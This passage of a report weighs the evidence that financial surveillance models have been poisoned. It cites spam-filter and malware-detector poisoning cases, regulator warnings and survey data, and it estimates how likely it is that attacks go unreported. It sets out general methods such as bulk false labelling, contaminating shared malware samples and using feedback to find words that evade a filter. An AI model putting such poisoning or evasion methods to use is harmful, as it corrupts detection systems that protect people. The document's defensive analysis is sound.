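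To prove poisoning, investigators would need more evidence than strange trades. They would need to identify the altered training records, show that a model trained without them behaves differently, and find signs that someone planted them deliberately. Even if this evidence exists in confidential files, it would not show that anyone had poisoned a surveillance model, because the article is about trading and risk models.

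### Attempts on spam and malware filters

Attackers have tried to poison models in other fields. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Groups of spammers used accounts they controlled to report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn from the false labels.

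MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a similar case from malware detection. Researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program to produce many altered versions of one sample and uploaded them to a site where security companies share suspicious files. Several companies' products then classified the altered files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run. The uploads had contaminated the data that detection models learn from. The motive is unclear.

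In both cases the attacker could contribute examples cheaply and in bulk, and the Gmail attackers could also set the labels. A trader needs a funded brokerage account to place orders and can't label them as legitimate. These cases therefore suggest that adversaries will try poisoning when it is easy, but they are weaker evidence that adversaries will try it on an exchange.

Early research on spam also shows that attackers depend heavily on feedback. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested adding random words to spam. Without feedback, only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through. He then sent one user 10,000 messages, each with a hidden image that revealed whether it had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. The second filter identified a small set of words that could carry spam past the first. Blocking remote images was enough to stop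 the attack. His attack was mainly evasion, but a poisoner also needs to know what works.

In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that retraining protected a spam filter against the attacks they had tested, even when the new training data included the attackers' messages. Those messages were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to recognise the attacks. Retraining would protect a surveillance model in this way only if analysts identified the misleading orders as manipulative.

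### Official and industry warnings

In 2020, regulators were more concerned about models failing together than about sabotage. *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020) sets out five ways in which wide use of deep learning could make the financial system more fragile. Gensler was then a professor at MIT and later chaired the SEC. According to Vereckey's summary in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, models built on the same data tend to make the same predictions, so firms may all buy or sell at once. None of the five routes involves a deliberate attack, but where firms rely on shared data, a poisoner could affect many of them by corrupting one dataset.

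By 2024, warnings about financial AI routinely included data poisoning. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing security information, listed it alongside the risks of third-party data in *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024). A month later, the US Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* warned that poisoning can occur at any stage of AI development and the supply chain. It described AI systems as more vulnerable than traditional software because they depend on the data used to train and test them.

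Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in his May speech *Monsters in the deep* whether a tiny change in prices, caused by bad luck or a malicious trader, could flip a model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". He was describing evasion, and stressed that the risks he discussed came from possible future systems rather than from anything he was seeing in the market. He also cited a Dutch survey in which proprietary trading firms mostly used simple regression models instead of neural networks.

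People in the industry seem less worried about attacks on models than about social engineering, which means deceiving employees into giving access or money. Before OSFI's workshop in May 2025, 71 percent of the participants who answered a questionnaire named social engineering among the sector's most acute AI-related security challenges, while only 10 percent named attacks on models. That ranking fits the calculations above, but it reflects opinion, and respondents may overlook attacks that are hard to notice.

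Kommersant's *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026) reports that Russian security firms estimated that 5 to 10 percent of targeted attacks on banks in 2026 would involve AI systems, and that one firm expected data poisoning to be a main tactic. These firms sell protection, and the article gives no example of a poisoned bank model. It names social engineering and malware as the most successful methods in 2025.

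In Arnold's column from late 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that AI could have extremely serious consequences for financial stability. Andrew Bailey, the head of the Bank of England, was concerned that mathematical breakthroughs by AI might weaken the encryption that protects financial data. Such warnings have become more urgent since 2020, but they still include no confirmed case of someone poisoning a surveillance model.

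### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

An institution could suffer a poisoning attack without anyone outside learning of it. Its surveillance team may mistake a targeted blind spot for ordinary errors. A team that finds poisoned data has little reason to publicise it, because that would reveal the weakness to other manipulators. Outside researchers can't check for poisoning themselves. Zeng and colleagues note that proprietary datasets and systems limit how far anyone can reproduce work on financial AI.

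Many firms may not have been looking for poisoning. The Global Risk Institute cites a Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 firms had no protection against attacks on their machine learning systems. One bank wanted to protect the client and employee information used in its models but had no plan for doing so. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), summarising what appears to be the same survey, reports that data poisoning was the respondents' main concern but that they were unclear about how to secure their systems against such threats. The survey is more than six years old, so some of these firms may have improved their defences since.

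A rough calculation shows how much the lack of reports can tell us. Suppose an institution has a 5 percent chance of recognising a poisoning attack and a 20 percent chance of making it public if it does. Each attack then has a 1 percent chance of becoming known. If there had been n independent attacks, the probability of hearing about none of them would be

$$0.99^{n}.$$

The chance of seeing no reports would be 90 percent with ten attacks and less than 1 percent with 500. On these invented figures, the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against widespread poisoning but almost no evidence against a handful of cases.

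Investigators could also discover poisoning from traders' messages, even if they noticed nothing wrong with a model. In spoofing cases they often read traders' chats, some of which discuss the false orders openly. If many traders were placing orders to mislead surveillance models, some would probably have written about it, and the messages might have appeared in a published case. A careful insider or a small group that wrote nothing down would not leave this kind of evidence.
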